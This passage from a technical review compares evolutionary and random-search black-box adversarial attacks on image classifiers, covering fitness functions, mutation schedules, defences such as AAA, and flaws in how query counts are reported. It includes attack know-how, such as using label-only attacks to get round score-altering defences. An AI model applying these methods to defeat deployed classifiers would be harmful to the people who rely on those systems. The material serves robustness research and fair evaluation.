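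### Populations and other ways of scoring

None of the experiments with random scaling, AAA, the dashed-line defence or gradient confusion included a genetic algorithm, differential evolution or CMA-ES. The closest method tested was NES, a gradient estimator. Under random scaling from 0.5 to 10, NES had a success rate of 79% on ResNet-18, compared with 60% for Square Attack. NES combines many scores at each step, which may have cancelled some of the noise, and CMA-ES might benefit in the same way when it averages its better candidates.

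A systematic distortion doesn't cancel out as random noise does. With the AAA defence, a CIFAR-10 network kept 86% accuracy after 2,500 queries from NES, compared with 12% without it. A varied population might still contain a candidate that jumps past a misleading interval, but selection could also keep favouring the wrong candidates.

Switching to another standard formula doesn't help the attacker much if it uses the same altered outputs. Chen and colleagues combined AAA with a network trained to resist attacks, and Square Attack left the network's accuracy at about 83% whether the attack used the logit margin, the probability margin or cross-entropy.

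An attacker can instead score candidates using information that the defence leaves intact. All four defences preserve the label or nearly do, so they offer little or no protection against label-only attacks. These attacks usually need more queries than score-based ones, but they can do better when the perturbation budget is large. With an L2 budget of 2.5 and 2,500 queries, Square Attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 63.46% accuracy when AAA altered the network's scores. The label-only RamBoAttack cut the undefended network's accuracy to 10.38%, and it should do about as well against AAA, which hardly changes the labels. A tester using only Square Attack would greatly overestimate this network's robustness.

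## Which fitness function works best, on the evidence so far?

No fitness function has proved best across attacks, and few experiments have compared them fairly by changing only the score while keeping the search, images and query limit the same. For untargeted attacks with score access, the logit margin has the best support, because it beat cross-entropy in Tariolle and Yger's comparison using Square Attack on ResNet-50. But Square Attack doesn't use a population, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a genetic algorithm, differential evolution or CMA-ES.

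### Two scores in a latent space

Nesmachnow and Toutouh come closest to a direct test in an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate is a list of numbers fed to their generative network, with 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for CIFAR-10 objects. The set of all such lists is the network's *latent space*. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws three candidates and takes the best, so only the order of the scores matters. They used the same settings for both scores, running 400 generations with 50 candidates for digits and 100 for objects.

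The first score, f₁, rewards low confidence in the top-ranked class. The second, f₂, rewards a near-tie between the top two classes and a low probability for the requested class.

| Share of images | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits: wrong label | 24% | 35% |
| Objects: wrong label | 58% | 75% |
| Digits: right label, top two probabilities within 0.1 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Objects: right label, top two probabilities within 0.1 | 6.2% | 1.0% |
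| Misclassified airplanes: wrong label above 90% confidence | 8.5% | 28.9% |

f₂ caused more errors on all ten kinds of object and on eight of the ten digits. The exceptions were 6 and 9, the hardest digits to attack, where f₁ found 3,918 misclassified nines and f₂ only 1,698.

The outputs that maximize each score help explain the overall result. f₁ is highest when all ten classes have a probability of 0.1, a tie that a tiny change could turn back into the right answer. f₂ is highest when two wrong classes share all the probability, so a candidate with the maximum score is always misclassified.

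The percentages count images generated during the searches rather than successful searches. A search that finds one error early and then breeds hundreds of variants adds them all to the total, so the figures don't show which score finds a first error sooner. Nesmachnow and Toutouh also say that every image was recognisable to people, but they describe no test with viewers. If the generative network sometimes drew a 3 that looked like a 9, the classifier would be right to call it a 9, but the image would still count as an error.

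The experiment doesn't show which of the usual scores works best either, because f₂ differs from f₁ in two ways at once and the study includes neither the margin nor the plain true-class probability.

### Other tests that change only the score

Chitic's *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks* compares L2 distance with structural similarity as measures of how similar a candidate is to the original image. The attack had to make the network classify one CIFAR-10 image from each class as each of the nine other classes, with at least 95% confidence. Over these 90 class pairs, it took an average of 42 generations with either measure. Structural similarity took about five times as long to compute per generation, so Chitic recommends L2.

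The tie may occur because the formula appears to weight the similarity term by one divided by the similarity measure. If so, the weight times the measure is 1 for every candidate, and neither measure can affect the ranking.

Chen and colleagues tested POBA-GA without access to the confidences, using the same genetic algorithm but estimating each confidence from the labels of 100 noisy copies. On VGG19, the success rate fell from 98% to 73%, and the average number of queries to the first success rose from 536 to 6,276. At 100 queries per candidate, 6,276 queries are enough to score only about 63 candidates, little more than one generation of 50. Many of the successes may have come from the initial noise, before selection had much effect.

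*On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* compares two versions of a differential evolution attack on five classifiers. One is designed only to cause an error, and the other also to minimise the number of changes. As expected, the first was faster and the second produced subtler changes.

The next table collects the clearest comparisons, including some from earlier sections.

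| Source | Change in the score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tariolle and Yger | cross-entropy to logit margin, untargeted | success 85.0% → 98.7% |
| Nesmachnow and Toutouh | f₁ to f₂, objects | misclassified images 58% → 75% |
| Williams and Li | Pareto domination to success first, targeted | success 8.6% → 44.2% |
| Williams and Li | the same change, untargeted | success 82.5% → 84.4% |
| Chen and colleagues | L2 penalty to S-shaped penalty | success 96% with both, L2 measure 25% lower |
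| Chen and colleagues | confidences to estimates from labels | success 98% → 73% |
| Liang and colleagues | PRFA's detector score to a combined score | mAP 0.31 → 0.27 on GFL |
| Zarzecki and Arabas | penalty weight 1 to 100, genetic algorithm | success 82% → 34% |

Some of the largest differences involve a score that hides progress or rewards the wrong thing, such as one with a penalty weight of 100. Avoiding such a score may matter more than choosing between two sensible ones, though that choice can matter too, as the margin's lead over cross-entropy shows.

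### The search method and the encoding

Nesmachnow and Toutouh's experiments also directly compare changing the score with changing the search. They ran f₂ in a local search that mutates a single candidate and restarts after 1,000 evaluations without improvement, and they gave the search the same number of evaluations as the evolutionary algorithm.

| Change | More misclassified digits | More misclassified objects |
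|---|---|---|
| f₁ to f₂, same evolutionary algorithm | 46% | 29% |
| Local search to evolutionary algorithm, same f₂ | 28% | 36% |

The choice of fitness function mattered more for digits, while the choice of search algorithm mattered more for objects. The search algorithm made a much larger difference in experiments by Qiu and colleagues, where the success rate of targeted attacks ranged from 4% to 77% across three algorithms that all used cross-entropy as the fitness function.

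In *Evolutionary Adversarial One-Pixel Attacks*, Clare, Marques and Correia (2024) compared a genetic algorithm, differential evolution and CMA-ES, with a random attack as a baseline, on one-pixel attacks against CIFAR-10 classifiers. They measured success rate, the number of evaluations, the number of different attacks found per image, coverage of the search space and image distortion, and ran statistical tests. They name no overall winner in the abstract.

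These measures can favour different algorithms. An attacker who needs one error wants a search that stops early, while a tester who wants to map every vulnerable pixel needs one that keeps exploring. The study is about which algorithm to choose, not which score to use. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* lists success rates for different algorithms, but they can't replace such a comparison because they come from different networks and datasets.

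The encoding of a perturbation can matter as much as the algorithm. A coarse perturbation was probably the main reason that GenAttack's median number of queries fell about ninefold on ImageNet. In *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models*, Botocan, Meier and Dolamic (2024) compared changes to scattered and adjoining pixels on four image-text models and two image-only models, altering less than 0.04% of each image, or about 20 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. The better arrangement depended on the model, so an encoding that makes an attack look strong on one network may be a poor choice against another.

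### Does an attack need a population?

Square Attack suggests that the fitness function alone doesn't determine how well an attack works. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) attribute much of its strength to the design of its mutations. For an L-infinity budget, the attack starts with stripes, then adds randomly placed squares. In each square, it shifts every colour channel up or down by the full budget, which gives eight possible colours.

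The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. On a CIFAR-10 image, the first covers 30% of the area by default, making it about 17 pixels wide. With a limit of 5,000 queries, the area halves after 5, 25, 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 queries, ending at about one pixel. The attack therefore makes large changes first and fine adjustments later, without keeping a second candidate.

Yatsura and colleagues replaced this schedule with a small neural network that chooses the size of each square from the number of queries used and the recent rate of improvement, and they used a second network to choose the colours. They trained both on a CIFAR-10 network whose gradients they could access, then used them to attack other networks without using those networks' gradients. Measured by accuracy under attack, the learned networks improved on the standard schedules by up to 5.6% on CIFAR-10 and up to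 20% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Better mutations alone can produce gains as large as some of those credited to a new score or a population.

Direct comparisons between population-based and single-candidate attacks have given mixed results. QuEry Attack matched Square Attack on ImageNet, and Williams and Li's attack no longer had a higher targeted success rate than Sparse-RS once both used the same comparison rule. The (1+1)-ES did far worse than CMA-ES, but it used much simpler mutations than Square Attack, so the lack of a population may not have been its main weakness.

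Two different baselines are called random search. Su and colleagues' version doesn't use the score until it finds an error, while Square Attack uses it at every step. An evolutionary attack has to beat the first kind to show that its fitness function guides the search, and the second to show that its population helps.

### Where evolutionary attacks stand

In recent comparisons, population-based attacks are among the strong black-box methods but not clearly ahead. Roith and colleagues' method easily beat NES in 2025. In 2026, Duwe and colleagues' label-only attack led on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-100, and IMPACT's results against the greedy STROKE depended on the network.

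There is less evidence on *adversarially trained* networks, which learn from perturbed images as well as ordinary ones, and it is older. In 2019, Chen and colleagues retrained networks once with perturbed images from five gradient attacks and once with images from POBA-GA. The table gives success rates on VGG19. AutoZOOM is a version of ZOO that searches a compressed space.

| Attack | No defence | Trained on gradient attacks | Trained on POBA-GA |
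|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 72% | 52% | 51% |
| ZOO | 90% | 78% | 74% |
| AutoZOOM | 100% | 79% | 76% |
| POBA-GA | 96% | 88% | 34% |

POBA-GA was the strongest attack on the network trained against gradient attacks and the weakest on the one trained against POBA-GA, so the ranking depended on which perturbations the defender had used. Both networks learned from a fixed set of perturbed images, which is a weaker defence than generating new ones against the network throughout training.

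Williams and Li's success rates in the table of score changes also come from a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks. Yatsura and colleagues tested their improved Square Attack on many networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to rank evolutionary attacks and random searches on such networks under the same conditions. Square Attack is more commonly used to test these networks, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks for measuring robustness, includes a version of it.

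### Query counts that leave out the failures

Many studies average the number of queries only over successful attacks. This can make a weak attack look efficient, because the average leaves out the hard images on which the attack failed. Suppose two attacks are each tested on 50 easy and 50 hard images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image.

| | Attack P | Attack Q |
|---|---|---|
| Each easy image | success after 400 queries | success after 300 |
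| Each hard image | failure after 10,000 | success after 3,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 100% |
| Average over successes | 400 | 1,650 |
| Average over all images | 5,200 | 1,650 |
| Average over images both solve | 400 | 300 |

P looks four times as efficient as Q by the usual measure, although Q is faster on every image. Averaging over all images corrects this, but the result depends on the chosen query limit. A plot of success rate against number of queries avoids both problems. In this example, it would show both attacks at 50% after 400 queries and Q at 100% after 3,000.

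The same thing happens in published results. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and a penalty weight of 0.1, Zarzecki and Arabas report that successful attacks took an average of 1.1 iterations with the optimiser INFO and 11.2 with the genetic algorithm, but INFO succeeded on only 26% of the images and the genetic algorithm on 61%. If each failure used all 500 iterations, the averages over all images are about 370 for INFO and 202 for the genetic algorithm. In one-pixel attacks on ImageNet by Roith and colleagues, one method used far fewer queries than differential evolution on its successful runs but succeeded far less often.

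Even a small difference in success rate can change a comparison of query counts. On VGG19, POBA-GA averaged 536 queries to its first success and AutoZOOM averaged 1,686, but POBA-GA failed on 4% of images while AutoZOOM succeeded on all of them. If each failure used the full 20,000 queries, POBA-GA's average would rise to about 1,315, and its advantage would shrink from about threefold to about 1.3-fold.

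Counting generations instead of queries can mislead in the same way. Chitic compared a classic evolutionary algorithm with an adapted one on four class pairs, using the same fitness function for both. The adapted algorithm needed 8% to 25% fewer generations, but it changed 150 candidates per generation, while the classic one changed at most 32. The adapted algorithm therefore needed at least 3.5 times as many new images.

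### Unequal conditions

A success rate also depends on the attack's goal and the change it is allowed to make to the image. On VGG19, POBA-GA succeeded on 96% of images in untargeted attacks and 82% in targeted ones. Comparing its targeted rate with another attack's untargeted rate would underrate it.

Papers don't always state their limit on perturbation size. Chen and colleagues report a 72% success rate for the Boundary Attack on VGG19, but that attack starts from a misclassified image and keeps it misclassified at every step. A rate below 100% makes sense only if some of these images weren't counted as successes, perhaps because the perturbation was too large. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were far smaller than POBA-GA's, with a per-pixel L2 measure of 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ against 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The success rates of the two attacks therefore measure different tasks.

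Copying results from earlier papers leaves further gaps. Roith and colleagues include a CMA-ES attack in one of their tables, but the attack's original paper has results for only one of the three networks they tested.

Uneven tuning can also favour one attack in a comparison. Chen and colleagues took the rival attacks' settings from the original papers, but chose POBA-GA's penalty weight after testing several values on ImageNet. Yatsura and colleagues retuned Square Attack and got gains large enough to reverse a narrow defeat.

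Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the query limit. After 600 queries, their area has halved four times if the limit is 5,000, but only twice if it is 50,000. A tester who takes the 600-query result from the longer run may therefore underrate how well the attack would do with a lower limit.
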